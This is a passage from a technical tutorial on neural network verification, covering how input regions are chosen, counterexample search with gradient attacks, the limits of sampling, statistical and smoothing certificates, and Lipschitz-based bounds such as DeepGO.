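Sensor readings have units, so an engineer can set limits on them directly. ACAS Xu properties limit the five quantities that describe the two aircraft. A proof covers every encounter within those limits, but it doesn't protect against a sensor that reports the wrong distance. The Collins Aerospace networks, which estimate the remaining life of a component, take 400 to 800 readings. Their robustness queries let 2 to 16 of these vary by 5 to 40 per cent, so a fault that disturbs more readings than the query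 varies is outside the region. The region also includes combinations of readings that the machinery could never produce, and a counterexample may be one of those.

MetaRoom concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly while it views an indoor object. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional scan of the room to compute the picture from each camera position, and recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel reached. The region is the box between those limits, which covers every picture from the scan along the chosen movement. Typical movements are 0.01 millimetres along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation about another, and a robot that rolls across a floor moves its camera much further. The box also contains many pictures that no camera position would give, because its 5,376 values vary independently while the camera moves along a single line.

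A generative model can keep such values consistent with each other. In cGAN, the benchmark with generated road scenes, the region is a small range for each of five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle and four that control the surroundings. Together, these numbers can change thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generative model shears, or slants, a handwritten digit, and the region is a ball around a typical amount of slant in the model's internal coordinates. In both benchmarks, the proof doesn't cover real images that the generative model can't reproduce or kinds of change it wasn't trained on, such as rotating a digit.

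For text, the safeNLP benchmark uses boxes around reworded chatbot questions and medical queries. The rewordings come from changing characters and words, and from rewriting whole sentences with a language model. Each box covers all of these rewordings but can miss others that people use. It can also contain sentences with a different meaning, and a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

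The input region can cover the whole input space when the network has few input variables. The cersyve benchmark concerns controllers for systems whose state consists of two to six numbers. A neural network marks some states as safe, and the verifier checks over the whole bounded state space that the marked states obey the safety constraints and that the system never leaves them once it is inside. The proof relies on a model of how the system moves, so it may not apply to a real machine that moves differently.

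The table gives the counts from the tools that settled the most queries in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What varies | Holds | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Five physical quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace (remaining life) | Sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Pixels, within limits set by camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| cGAN | Distance and four scene variables | 8 | 12 | 1 |
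| Distribution shift | Slant of a digit | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 30-number sentence representation | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| cersyve | Whole state of a controlled system | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The rows don't show which kinds of region are more difficult, because the networks and properties differ too. In the safeNLP row, 61 per cent of queries have a counterexample, even though the designers trained the networks to resist changes within these boxes.

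#### A region taken from the training data

Another way to match the region to normal use is to measure what the network does on real inputs. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies an Audi network that reads camera images and suggests where a car should drive next. When every pixel could take any value from 0 to 1, verification always produced counterexamples, but experts rejected them as unrealistic, for example because the images had no texture.

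They instead recorded the values of neurons near the output while the network processed its training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the region was limited to that range for that neuron. Separate ranges were too loose, so in some cases they also limited the difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. Because these neurons were near the output, the verifier had to analyse only the last few layers. A second network used the same neurons' values to determine whether the road in the picture bent to the right.

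With this region, Cheng and colleagues proved that the driving network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on. Both results depend on the second network to recognise right-hand bends, and the proof does not cover any it misses. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance.

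The proof also assumes that neuron values stay within their recorded ranges when the network is in use. A program in the car can check this for every image and warn when a value falls outside its range. No comparable check works for a pixel box around a test image, since few images on the road will be close to any test image.

### The largest radius a verifier can prove

Enlarging a region never lowers its largest confidence gap, because the larger region still contains every input in the smaller one. A given upper bound is therefore less likely to hold over the larger region. It is usually harder to prove as well, because the bound the verifier computes tends to be further from the true maximum.

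The running example shows both effects. For a box of radius r around (0, 0), the largest gap is 2r − 2.5. The crude method of bounding each logit separately gives z_B ≤ 4r and z_A ≥ 2.5 − 2r, so its upper bound on the gap is 6r − 2.5. This bound exceeds the largest gap by 4r, so it gets looser as the box grows.

| Radius | Largest gap | Crude upper bound | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.0 | −1.0 | holds |
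| 0.4 | −1.7 | −0.1 | holds |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | unknown |
| 1 | −0.5 | +3.5 | unknown |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | +6.5 | unknown |

The property is true for every radius below 1.25, but the crude method can prove it only below about 0.417. Real networks show the same trade-off between the size of the region and what can be proved. Ladner and colleagues report that one architecture, trained separately for each radius, gave correct and proved answers for 66 per cent of test images at a radius of 2/255 and 35 per cent at 8/255.

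A person who has no particular radius in mind can search for the largest one that the verifier can prove. The usual method is bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. In the example, radius 0 is safe and radius 2 is not, since B leads by 1.5 at (2, 0). The search then goes as follows:

1. At radius 1 the bound is +3.5, so the answer is "unknown" and the search moves down.
2. At 0.5 the bound is +0.5, and the search moves down again.
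3. At 0.25 the bound is −1.0. The property holds, so the search moves up.
4. At 0.375 the bound is −0.25, and the property holds.
5. At 0.4375 the bound is +0.125, and the answer is "unknown".
6. At 0.40625 the bound is −0.0625, and the property holds.

After six calls to the verifier, the largest proved radius is 0.406. This is a lower bound on the true safe radius, 1.25, because the search stops where the method can no longer prove safety, and the network may still be safe at much larger radii. A counterexample gives an upper bound, and here the tie at (1.25, 0) shows that no radius of 1.25 or more is safe. A better verifier raises the lower bound for the same network, so two networks' proved radii are comparable only if the same method produced both.

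Researchers define the true safe radius in two ways. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines it as the smallest radius at which the network assigns some input a class other than the correct one, so a misclassified image has a radius of zero. The paper calls proved lower bounds on this radius certificates. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius by the class the network assigns to the reference input, so a misclassified image can have a large radius.

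### Certificates and security

A deployed system has no correct label to compare with, so it can only certify the network's own answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base their main objection to certified robustness on this fact in *Position*. If an attacker alters an image enough to change the network's answer and then submits it, the system computes a certificate around the altered image and so certifies the wrong answer. A network that gave every input the same class would be certified everywhere but useless.

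Their second objection is that an attacker need not stay inside the region. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change it by a large amount in every norm. An attacker can also choose a norm that the certificate covers badly. Cullen and colleagues prove a general form of the conversion between norms given earlier. Many certified radii are too small to include every change that a person can't see. Certificates may also help attackers who can read them, because they can use them to rule out inputs that are not worth trying. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They fear "security theater", in which a company relies on the word "guaranteed" and neglects its other defences.

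Still, a certificate removes one class of failure completely. If the network classifies an image correctly and a verifier has proved the answer constant within 2/255, no change that small can cause an error, whatever method the attacker uses. Defences without proofs have often stopped known attacks and then failed against new ones. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for an attacker who stays within the certified norm and radius, and that it can improve security, but they doubt that users will understand how narrow it is.

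If the attacker's changes have a known limit, a certificate can also show that an attack did not change the network's answer for a received image. Suppose the limit is 2/255 and the system certifies the received image to a radius of 3/255. The original image is within 2/255 of the received one, so it lies inside the certified box and the network gives it the same class. That class may still be wrong, but the network would have made the same mistake on the original. A system can refuse to act on any image with a certified radius below the limit, although it will also refuse some harmless images because the verifier's bound is too loose.

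That argument depends on the limit, and nobody can impose one on an attacker who can alter the whole picture. But accidental disturbances can have a known limit. For example, a manufacturer can state the maximum error of a pressure sensor, and a box of that radius around the true pressure contains every reading a working sensor can give.

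## Searching for a counterexample and what sampling cannot show

Given a property and a region, most tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. Each trial only requires running the network, and one valid counterexample ends the task. Without this search, the verifier could spend its whole time limit trying to prove something false. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), De Palma, Bunel and colleagues ran a 40-step search before their verifier began splitting the problem into cases.

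Such searches settle a large share of real queries. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the winning tool settled 3,164 queries, 1,182 of them (37 per cent) by finding a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also report that SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, found 1,007 counterexamples with a single standard search method. The organisers reran the network on every reported input. The input had to lie exactly within the region, but a tool still earned full points if the outputs missed the counterexample condition by no more than 0.0001.

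A failed search also shows how tight the verifier's bound must be. The largest gap it finds is the lower bound L from the first section, and a proof needs an upper bound between L and zero. If L is −0.001, the verifier's bound has to be within 0.001 of the true maximum.

### Random sampling

The simplest search picks inputs at random. To see how it can fail, change the constant 2.5 in the running example to 1.9, so that the gap becomes

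g(x) = h1 + h2 − 1.9

At (1, 0) the gap is +0.1, so the property is false. The gap is zero or more wherever x1 is at least 0.95, and also in two small triangles near the right-hand corners. These regions have a total area of 0.1025, and the square has an area of 4, so the property fails on 2.56 per cent of the square.

A point drawn uniformly from the square therefore passes with a probability of 97.44 per cent. The probability that 100 independent points all pass, even though the network is unsafe, is 0.9744 to the power of 100, or about 7.5 per cent. It takes 116 points to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. If the constant were 1.99, only 0.25 per cent of the square would fail, and 100 points would all pass 78 per cent of the time.

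The problem is much worse for images. Suppose a network fails only when each of 100 pixels lies in the upper half of its permitted range. Then only 1 in 2^100 of the permitted images makes the network fail, and no computer could draw enough random images to find one.

Clean samples do limit how large the failing share can plausibly be. If a share p of the region fails, n independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

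p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n samples without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3/n of the inputs fail. For 100 samples the limit is 3 per cent, which is consistent with the true 2.56 per cent. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the failing share were larger than the limit, n samples would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time.

The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. If the same network is used only on inputs with x1 between 0.9 and 1, it fails on 51 per cent of them, and a uniform sample from the whole square with no failures does not reveal that failure rate.

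An adversary chooses inputs instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. An adversary who wants class B needs only one failing input, and can choose (1, 0) every time whether the failing share is 2.56 per cent or one in a billion. More samples lower the upper bound on the failing share, but never to zero. To turn sampled points into a proof, a verifier needs extra information, such as a limit on how fast the gap can change between them.

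### Following the gradient

A better search uses the network's weights to decide where to look next. The gradient of the gap, written ∇g(x), lists how fast the gap rises as each input value increases. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that makes the network's answer worse and returns it to the region if it has left. Despite the name, the search here moves uphill, because it tries to raise the gap. For a box, the usual update is

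x_new = clip(x + α · sign(∇g(x)))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, 0 or −1, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size, α. The clip function sets any value outside its limits to the nearest limit. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes only one such step. If there are several rival classes, the search can run once for each.

In the running example with the constant 1.9, suppose the search starts at (0.3, 0.1) with a step size of 0.25. Both ReLUs are active, so the gap is 2 x1 − 1.9 and its gradient is (2, 0). The search moves to (0.55, 0.1), then (0.8, 0.1), then (1.05, 0.1), which clipping changes to (1, 0.1). The gap there is +0.1, so the search has found a counterexample in three steps, while 100 random points can miss it.

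The same search never moves if it starts at (−0.5, 0.2). Both ReLUs receive negative inputs there, so the gap is −1.9 and small changes to the input don't affect it. The gradient is zero throughout this left-hand quarter of the square, while a start anywhere inside the other three quarters leads to a counterexample. Restarting from random points solves the problem here, because the chance that ten starts all land in the flat quarter is about one in a million.

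Restarts do not help much when the failing area is narrow and the gradient elsewhere gives no hint of it. Take a network with one input between −1 and 1 and a gap of −0.5 everywhere, and add

100 × (ReLU(x − 0.49) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.51))

These three neurons raise the gap to +0.5 at x = 0.5 and leave it unchanged outside the interval from 0.49 to 0.51. The gradient is zero over the other 99 per cent of the range. Different weights could make the spike a thousand times narrower, so for any fixed number of random starts there is a network on which the search will probably fail. When a search finds no counterexample, the inputs it did not try may still include one. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

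### What strong attacks miss

Running an exact verifier on the same images as PGD can show whether PGD misses many counterexamples in trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues made this comparison on handwritten-digit classifiers in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Their verifier found a counterexample for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which it had failed.

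The table shows their results for one architecture, with a separately trained network for each L-infinity radius. The second column gives the share of unmodified images that the network misclassified. The next two columns add the images for which each method found a counterexample. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Radius | Misclassified unchanged | Total with PGD | Total with exact verification | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
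|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a radius of 0.4, the network withstood PGD on 61 per cent of images, but it could withstand every attack within that radius on only 51 per cent. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the smallest harmful change was close to the permitted radius.

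That pattern fits an attack that nearly finds the smallest harmful change. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used verification to compute the smallest change for a small digit classifier, and found that a leading attack came within 12 per cent of it. Suppose the smallest harmful change to an image is 0.095 and the attack finds one of 0.105. The attack is only about 11 per cent off, but it finds no harmful change within a radius of 0.1, so the image looks safe.

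Strong attacks are still useful for estimating robustness. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard, but it also found in experiments that the best attacks estimate the distance to the decision boundary very reliably. Both can be true because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A small average error may not matter when comparing two networks across thousands of images, but a claim that one region is safe is false if the attack missed even one counterexample there.

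When an attack misses a counterexample, the miss can affect which networks are selected for use. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) measures how strongly several trained networks can disagree and discards the ones that disagree most. One test used Aurora, a system that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. Measuring the disagreement with a verifier left only good models. When FGSM or PGD replaced the verifier, a bad model remained, because an attack can underestimate how far two networks disagree.

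How reliably PGD finds counterexamples depends on the problem. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's PGD found all 662 known counterexamples on safeNLP, the chatbot and medical-query benchmark, and all 33 on a benchmark of colour photographs. On ACAS Xu it found only 38 of 47, although those networks have just five inputs, so a small number of inputs evidently does not make a gradient search reliable.

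Verifiers can find some of the remaining counterexamples during the proof by dividing the region into smaller parts and searching each one. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that PyRAT disproves more properties when it splits the problem, partly for this reason. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) uses a verifier to collect several counterexamples for one input. It excludes a small area around each one before searching again, and can find failures that do not lie along the single direction FGSM follows. This is less informative than a comparison with PGD because FGSM is a weak attack.

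### When a tool treats samples as a proof

SobolBox, which Sarthak Das entered in the 2026 competition, infers that a property holds from the most extreme outputs it can find. It runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which covers a region more evenly than random points do. It then runs optimisation methods from the most promising points to search for each output's minimum and maximum. If it finds a counterexample, it returns "violated". If no outputs within the resulting ranges would violate the property, it returns "holds". *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes a tool that works the same way with a different sampling scheme.

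Sampling gives a lower bound on the maximum gap, but a safety proof needs an upper bound. Every sampled output is a real output, so the sampled range lies inside the true range. If the largest sampled gap is −0.02, the true maximum may still be +0.1. The tool's description in the competition report calls its "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox's "holds" answers were usually right, as far as the competition organisers could tell. The organisers credited it with 204 "holds" answers and marked two other answers wrong, both on cGAN, the benchmark with generated road scenes. SobolBox found ten counterexamples there and the leading tools found twelve, so it most likely answered "holds" for the other two, but the published count does not distinguish false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

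The 204 credited answers are not all confirmed either. The organisers accepted "holds" unless some tool produced a valid counterexample. On cGAN they credited SobolBox with nine "holds" answers, while each of the two leading tools proved only eight. The error rate of around one in a hundred depends on which properties the benchmarks contain, so it is no guarantee for the next network.

SobolBox found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples, four more than SuperSimple's PGD. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs and a limit of 20 seconds per query, it found only 203 of 662. Spreading points over the five dimensions of ACAS Xu is practical, but in 30 dimensions even a very large sample leaves most of the region far from any point. The short time limit may also have reduced the number found.

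### Measuring how much of a region fails

Statistical methods make a weaker claim that sampling can support, rather than a claim about every input. This is often useful in its own right, because a verdict of "violated" doesn't show how common the failures are. The running example is unsafe with a constant of either 1.9 or 1.5, but 2.6 per cent of the square fails at 1.9 and 14.1 per cent at 1.5.

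With 10,000 uniform samples, the estimate of that share for the first network would usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the truth. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the share the adversarial density and looks for the largest input change at which it stays negligible. The radii it found closely followed those at which strong attacks began to succeed. The estimate applies to inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and it suits accidental noise or a comparison between two networks that both have counterexamples.

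Some methods prove bounds on the probability of failure instead of estimating it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe output. The gap between them is the probability that the method has not classified as safe or unsafe. On ACAS Xu, it consistently left a smaller gap than ProbStar, an earlier tool, in comparable time. Such methods are a better choice when a regulator or engineer has set a maximum failure rate and knows the input distribution.

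#### Listing the safe areas

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) also try to locate the safe inputs in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. Their method, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 random points from a box. It lists the box as safe if all of them pass and as unsafe if all fail. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size. In the running example with the constant 1.9, the first cut could separate the left half of the square, where the gap never exceeds −0.9. All the samples there would pass, and the method would continue with the right half.

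The guarantee comes from the same formula as the 3/n rule. If more than 0.5 per cent of a box fails, then n samples all pass with probability below 0.995^n. Reaching 99.9 per cent confidence in one box therefore takes 1,379 samples. The method may list thousands of boxes, and reaching the same confidence for 10,000 boxes together takes about 3,220 samples per box. With 3,500, Marzari and colleagues can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of any listed safe box fails.

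For one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to list 2,462 boxes covering 97.47 per cent of the region. An estimate from a million random points put the safe share at 99.25 per cent, so the list left out a little of the safe area. On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe computed a safe share of 78.5 per cent in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1 per cent.

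A listed box can still contain a counterexample. If the constant in the running example were 1.9999, only 0.0025 per cent of the square would fail, and there would be a 92 per cent chance that all 3,500 samples passed. ε-ProVe would then list the entire square as safe, and its guarantee would be true even though (1, 0) is a counterexample. The method is most useful for finding parts of the input space where the network needs retraining, or for describing where a controller usually behaves well.

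#### Random inputs with known variation

If sensor noise has no upper limit, no finite box contains every possible reading. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, instead choose an ellipsoid that contains the input with at least a stated probability. They try to prove that every input in the ellipsoid gives a safe output. If they succeed, a random input gives a safe output with at least that probability.

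Suppose the input to the running example with the constant 1.9 has a mean of (0, 0), and each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap is negative at every distance below 0.95 from the centre. With no other knowledge of the distribution, a standard inequality shows that the probability of a safe output is at least 91 per cent. If the noise is Gaussian, this lower bound rises to 99.998 per cent. The method draws no samples, so an unlucky sample cannot affect the result. The probabilities reflect only uncertainty in the input, and they depend on the assumed mean and variation being accurate.

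The distribution of real data is rarely known, so developers use a test set as a sample from it. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, start from a standard bound for this setting. With 10,000 independent test examples not used in training, it implies with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. They then tighten the bound using regions where a verifier has proved the network correct. By their formula, if these regions hold half of the probability, the margin falls to 1.0 point. They assume this probability is known, but in practice someone would have to estimate it. The bound applies to future inputs of the same kind as the test set, so it can forecast ordinary performance but gives no guarantee against an attacker.

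### Conformal methods

Conformal methods make a statement about the next input without assuming a particular distribution, provided it comes from the same source as a set of earlier inputs, so that any order of the inputs would be equally likely. If 99 random inputs are drawn from a region and the largest gap among them is recorded, the gap at a hundredth random input has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding that value, because each of the 100 inputs is equally likely to have the largest gap. Even when the recorded value is negative, the 1 per cent applies to the draw of all 100 inputs and does not limit the share of inputs that fail, given the particular 99 already drawn.

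Two competition tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods as well as proofs. NNV's developers write that these methods scale better to larger networks and input sets but provide only probabilistic guarantees. They are a reasonable choice when the inputs vary by accident and no verifier can handle the network.

In classification, the same reasoning can produce a set of possible answers. For each of 99 labelled images, a developer computes the largest confidence gap of any rival class over the correct one. The ninetieth smallest value becomes the threshold. For a new image, the system treats each class in turn as the correct one, computes the same gap, and keeps the class if the gap is no higher than the threshold. The set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This suits a system that can pass a case to a person when the set has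 more than one class.

An attacker who alters the new image breaks the assumption that it comes from the same source as the others. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a verifier to restore the guarantee for changes of limited size. One way is to compute, for each class, a lower bound on its largest gap over the box around the received image. The original image is somewhere in that box, so any class that would have been in its set stays in. The guarantee holds even if the verifier's bounds are loose, but looser bounds add more classes to the set and make it less useful.

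### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that sampling can certify it against every small change to the input. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, and suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, above one half, on a noisy copy. The winner then stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

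σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The formula works because a small change in the input shifts the noise distribution only slightly, so the probability of each class cannot change abruptly. Samples around one point can therefore be used to bound these probabilities at every nearby point.

The chance of error comes from having to estimate p. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, p is at least 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the certified radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all received the same class, the radius would be 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation extends it by about half.

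The one-input network with the spike chooses the rival class at x = 0.5. With σ = 0.25, only about 1.6 per cent of noisy copies of that input land where the rival wins, so the vote goes to the intended class, with a certified radius of about 0.54. The counterexample still exists in the original network, and anyone who uses that network without the noise has no protection from it.

*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, defines probabilistic verification as a method that, whenever a counterexample exists, refuses the certificate with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. Uniform sampling cannot meet this requirement, because almost every sample will miss a narrow enough spike. Smoothing meets it for the averaged classifier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) therefore describes smoothing's certificate as probabilistic and a verifier's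 as deterministic.

Smoothing comes closest of the statistical methods to what a verifier proves, because its result covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker. It needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks too large for a verifier to analyse. It is the better choice when an L2 radius describes the threat and the system has time to run the network thousands of times per decision. A controller that must respond within milliseconds, or an existing network that nobody may modify, needs a bound on the network itself.

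## Proving a bound from sampled points with a Lipschitz constant

A limit on how fast the gap can change between samples turns them into a proof. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d, in some chosen norm, changes the gap by at most K × d. The number K is then a Lipschitz constant of the gap. If the gap at a sampled input is g, every input within a distance r of it satisfies

gap ≤ g + K r

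The sample proves the property within any radius r for which g + K r is below zero. With several rival classes, the same check applies to each gap. Any value larger than a valid K is also valid but gives a looser bound. A value that is too small can give a false proof.

### Covering the square with samples

The square in the running example is a ball of radius 1 in the L-infinity norm. The simplest way to find a K is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change and multiply the bounds. If x1 and x2 each move by at most 1, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each move by at most 2, so the first layer magnifies a change at most twofold. ReLU never magnifies a change. The gap is h1 + h2 − 2.5, which moves by at most 2 if h1 and h2 each move by at most 1. Multiplying the three bounds gives K = 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

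The gap at the centre is −2.5, so a single sample there gives a bound of −2.5 + 4 × 1 = +1.5, which leaves the property undecided. Dividing the square into smaller cells and sampling the centre of each lowers the bound.

| Grid | Radius of each cell | Highest sampled gap | Upper bound with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 1 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 by 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 by 3 | 0.33 | −1.17 | +0.17 |
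| 4 by 4 | 0.25 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 by 5 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

The 5 by 5 grid proves the property with 25 samples.

A smaller valid K makes 24 of those samples unnecessary. Multiplying the layers' constants overestimates K because h1 and h2 cannot both change at their fastest together. h1 changes fastest when x1 and x2 move in the same direction, and h2 when they move in opposite directions. Apart from its constant term, the gap equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2 x1, depending on which ReLUs are active, and none of these changes by more than 2 when each input moves by at most 1. The smallest valid constant is therefore K = 2. The centre alone now gives an upper bound of −2.5 + 2 = −0.5, which equals the largest gap.

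For images, K matters far more. A grid with five cells along each of 784 pixels would need 5^784 samples, or about 10^548, and even two cells per pixel would need about 10^236. Halving K doubles the radius each sample covers, which in 784 dimensions divides the number of cells by about 2^784.

### How DeepGO chooses its samples

A uniform grid samples regions where the gap is far below zero as densely as regions where it is close to zero. DeepGO, which Ruan and colleagues built in 2018, uses the results so far to decide where to sample next. They describe a search for a minimum, which finds the maximum of the gap when applied to the gap's negative.

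With one input, take two neighbouring samples at a and b. The gap cannot rise faster than K per unit from either of them, so it must stay below two straight lines, one climbing to the right from a and the other climbing to the left from b. The lines meet at

x = (a + b)/2 + (g(b) − g(a))/(2K)

and their height there is

(g(a) + g(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2

Repeating this for every pair of neighbours gives a sawtooth curve that lies above the gap everywhere. Its highest peak is an upper bound on the gap, and DeepGO samples next at the input where that peak occurs.

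To follow the method in the running example, fix x2 at 0, so that the gap is 2 ReLU(x1) − 2.5, and use K = 4:

1. The samples at the ends, −1 and 1, have gaps of −2.5 and −0.5. The single tooth is at x1 = 0.25 and has a height of +2.5.
2. The gap at 0.25 is −2.0. This sample replaces the tooth with two lower ones, both +0.25 high.
3. Samples below these two teeth, at −0.3125 and 0.8125, have gaps of −2.5 and −0.875. The highest remaining tooth is at −0.3125.

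The five samples are enough to prove that the gap stays below −0.31 along this line. The largest sampled gap is −0.5, so the true maximum lies between −0.5 and −0.31. DeepGO stops when these two limits differ by at most a chosen tolerance, ε.

For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. It searches over x1, and for each value it tries, it runs a full search over x2 to find the largest gap there. Each inner search is accurate only to within a tolerance, and Ruan and colleagues prove that these errors add up from level to level. The number of samples, however, multiplies at each level. If every search took five samples, two inputs would need 25 samples, eight would need 390,625, and 784 would need 5^784, the same as for the grid.

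#### The experiments

Ruan and colleagues first used DeepGO to compute the output ranges of six networks with two inputs each, to within 0.01. It took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds per network. SHERLOCK, which combines local search with exact optimisation, took almost ten minutes on the six-layer network, which DeepGO finished in 15.1 seconds. Reluplex timed out on four of the six networks. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex came from an earlier paper that used a 23-core workstation, while DeepGO ran on a laptop.

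They concluded that DeepGO's performance does not depend on network size. A network with 1,000 neurons took less time than one with 500, but both had only two inputs. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate at each sample, and extra layers often raise the smallest K that anyone can prove.

The second set of experiments used seven image classifiers with 5 to 19 layers, trained on handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels. Eight pixels in a patch could take any value, and the other 188 stayed fixed. None of the networks was safe for every image and patch. For one image of a "9", changing the same eight pixels could not lower one network's confidence in "9" below 94.2 per cent, but it could lower another's to 1.8 per cent and make it answer "8".

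These networks were much deeper than those that exact tools could handle at the time. DeepGO also accepted sigmoid and softmax layers, because it needs only a limit on how fast the output changes. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later tool that applies to any Lipschitz-continuous network, including recurrent ones, whose connections loop back.

### Where DeepGO's guarantee fails

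The sawtooth gives a sound bound whenever K is valid, but the published theorem that turns this bound into a safety verdict has errors. The theorem takes a maximum over classes that include the intended one, so the maximum is exactly zero for a safe network. Any error in the upper bound then puts it above zero, and the network fails the theorem's test, which requires a bound of at most zero.

The published definition of the bound also allows the opposite mistake, certifying an unsafe network as safe. Under this definition, the bound may exceed the true maximum by at most ε, but it may also fall below the maximum. If a rival leads by 0.03 somewhere in the region, a "bound" of −0.01 satisfies the definition, and the network counts as safe under the theorem. Taking the maximum over only the rivals and using the height of the highest tooth as the bound fixes both problems.

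Even then, the tolerance ε leaves some cases undecided. The computed bound can be up to ε above the largest gap, so it is certain to be negative only if the largest gap is below −ε. In the image experiments, the outputs were confidences and ε was 0.05, so the result could be inconclusive if another class came within five percentage points of the intended class. A smaller ε narrows this range but requires more samples.

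The most serious problem is that DeepGO can update K during the search using an estimate from the samples. Ruan and colleagues propose this because a smaller K makes the search faster. The estimate is the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, multiplied by a factor η slightly above one. The search stops after finitely many samples, when this estimate may still be far too low. Ruan and colleagues argue that the update does no harm, but their argument relies on the estimate eventually exceeding the true constant as the samples fill the region.

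Re-estimating K from the samples can produce a false proof, as it does for the one-input network from the previous section, whose gap is −0.5 except at a narrow spike. The samples at −1 and 1 miss the spike, so the estimated slope is zero, whatever the value of η. The upper bound then equals the best sample, −0.5, and the search stops. With the true K of 100, the first bound would be +99.5 and the search would continue. Re-estimating K therefore reduces the method to sampling, which does not guarantee a bound.

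### Finding a K that is valid

A valid K has to come from the network's weights. Multiplying the layers' norms always gives a valid K, and Szegedy and colleagues used this method in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples. For L2 distances, a layer's norm is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

The product can be extremely loose in deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a product of about 3 × 10^10 for a random network with 30 hidden layers. The network's actual rate of change at the centre of the region studied was 0.0015. The output of one layer rarely points in the direction that the next layer stretches the most, so multiplying the layers' maximum stretches overestimates the network's rate of change.

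Computing the smallest valid K exactly is NP-hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) turns the task into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reports tests of this method. For a network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, it found the exact value, 12.1, in 16 seconds, while the product of the norms was 24.3. With 64 neurons per layer, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

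#### Local constants

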